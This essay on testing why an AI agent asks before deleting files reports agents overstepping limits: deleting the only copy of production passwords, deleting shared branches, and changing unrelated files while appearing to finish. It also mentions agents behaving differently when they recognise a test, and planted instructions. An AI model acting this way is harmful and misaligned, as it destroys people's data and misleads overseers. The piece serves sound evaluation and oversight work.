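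### An agent that asks before deleting files

Suppose an AI agent has tidied a firm's shared folders for six months and always asked before deleting a file. The managers believe it respects permission. At least two other explanations fit the same record.

The first is that the software includes an instruction to ask. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces such instructions, which list deleting files among the actions that need the user's confirmation. Suppose the firm's software has a shorter rule that mentions only deletion.

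The second is that the agent asks when it is unsure whether a deletion would help with the task, and goes ahead when it is sure. Qu and colleagues asked agents to tidy a folder of five files, one of which held the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four agents deleted that file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies.

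The three explanations lead to different expectations in cases like these:

| Divergent case | It respects permission | The software's rule makes it ask | It asks only when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm removes the rule from the software | Asks | Deletes | Asks about doubtful files |
| Emptying a file would free space without deleting it | Asks | Empties it | Empties it if this clearly helps |
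| Another team's apparently useless file is in the way | Asks | Asks | Deletes it |
| The owner has authorised deleting a file that looks valuable | Deletes it | Asks | Asks |

The last row is the weakest test, because an agent that respects permission might still check. More than one explanation may also be partly right. When Qu and colleagues removed an explicit statement of what the agent was allowed to do from 76 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 15.8% of them, up from 3.9%. How much the wording matters depends on the situation. With another model, GLM-4.6, the effect was 17.1 percentage points on those tasks but only 2.6 when the researchers also varied other features.

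To run the tests, the firm should copy its folders, fill the copies with realistic dummy files and disconnect them from everything else. It can then run each case about 30 times with the crucial detail and 30 times without. It should mix the cases into ordinary work, since the agent may behave differently if it recognises a test.

The firm should compare the contents of every folder before and after each run, using a record that the agent can't edit, rather than ask the agent why it asked. The answer "I wanted your permission" would fit all three explanations. Checking only whether the agent finished the job would miss changes to other files. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases while still appearing to finish the task.

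| What the tests support | Deletions the firm can undo | Deletions it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| The software's rule makes it ask | Allow them in this software, with the rule in place | Have the file system block them until a person approves |
| It asks only when unsure | Allow them in folders with backups, and review a daily list | Remove the agent's ability to make them |
| It respects permission | Allow them, with spot checks | Require a person's approval for each one |
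| No clear answer | Treat it as asking only when unsure | Remove the agent's ability to make them |

Even the best result doesn't justify leaving permanent deletions to the agent. By the rule of three, after 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1%. If a wrong deletion costs £50 to reverse, the expected loss is at most about 50p per deletion. If it destroys records worth £50,000, the expected loss could be £500, and reducing that to 50p would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. It would be far cheaper to keep every deleted file for a month, which moves most deletions into the middle column. The rest should be few enough for a person to read each request properly.

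If the agent does delete the wrong file, the firm will again have several possible explanations. Anthropic lists four: the agent was overeager, it misjudged who owned the file, somebody had planted instructions in something it read, or it was pursuing a goal of its own. Blocking the action works in all four cases, as Anthropic says, but the firm needs to know the cause to prevent it from happening again. For example, clear ownership labels would help an agent that had misjudged who owned the file, but wouldn't protect against planted instructions.

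The results apply only to the version the firm tested. An update may even aim to change this habit, since *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) lists encouraging more initiative and reducing repeated confirmation as possible purposes of updating an assistant's instructions. The firm should therefore save its test cases and rerun them, with some new ones, whenever the model, software or instructions change.

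*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for this, the probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request, and *g*ₜ(*x*) is what version *t* does with it, such as ask, delete or refuse. If 6 of 200 saved cases change, *D* is 3%, and somebody should look at those six. Some may be improvements, such as when the agent no longer asks about a file whose owner has already authorised the deletion. *D* would not count cases where the agent still asks but now describes the file wrongly, so the firm also has to check the content of the questions. Until it has done this, the new version should be able to delete only files that the firm can restore.
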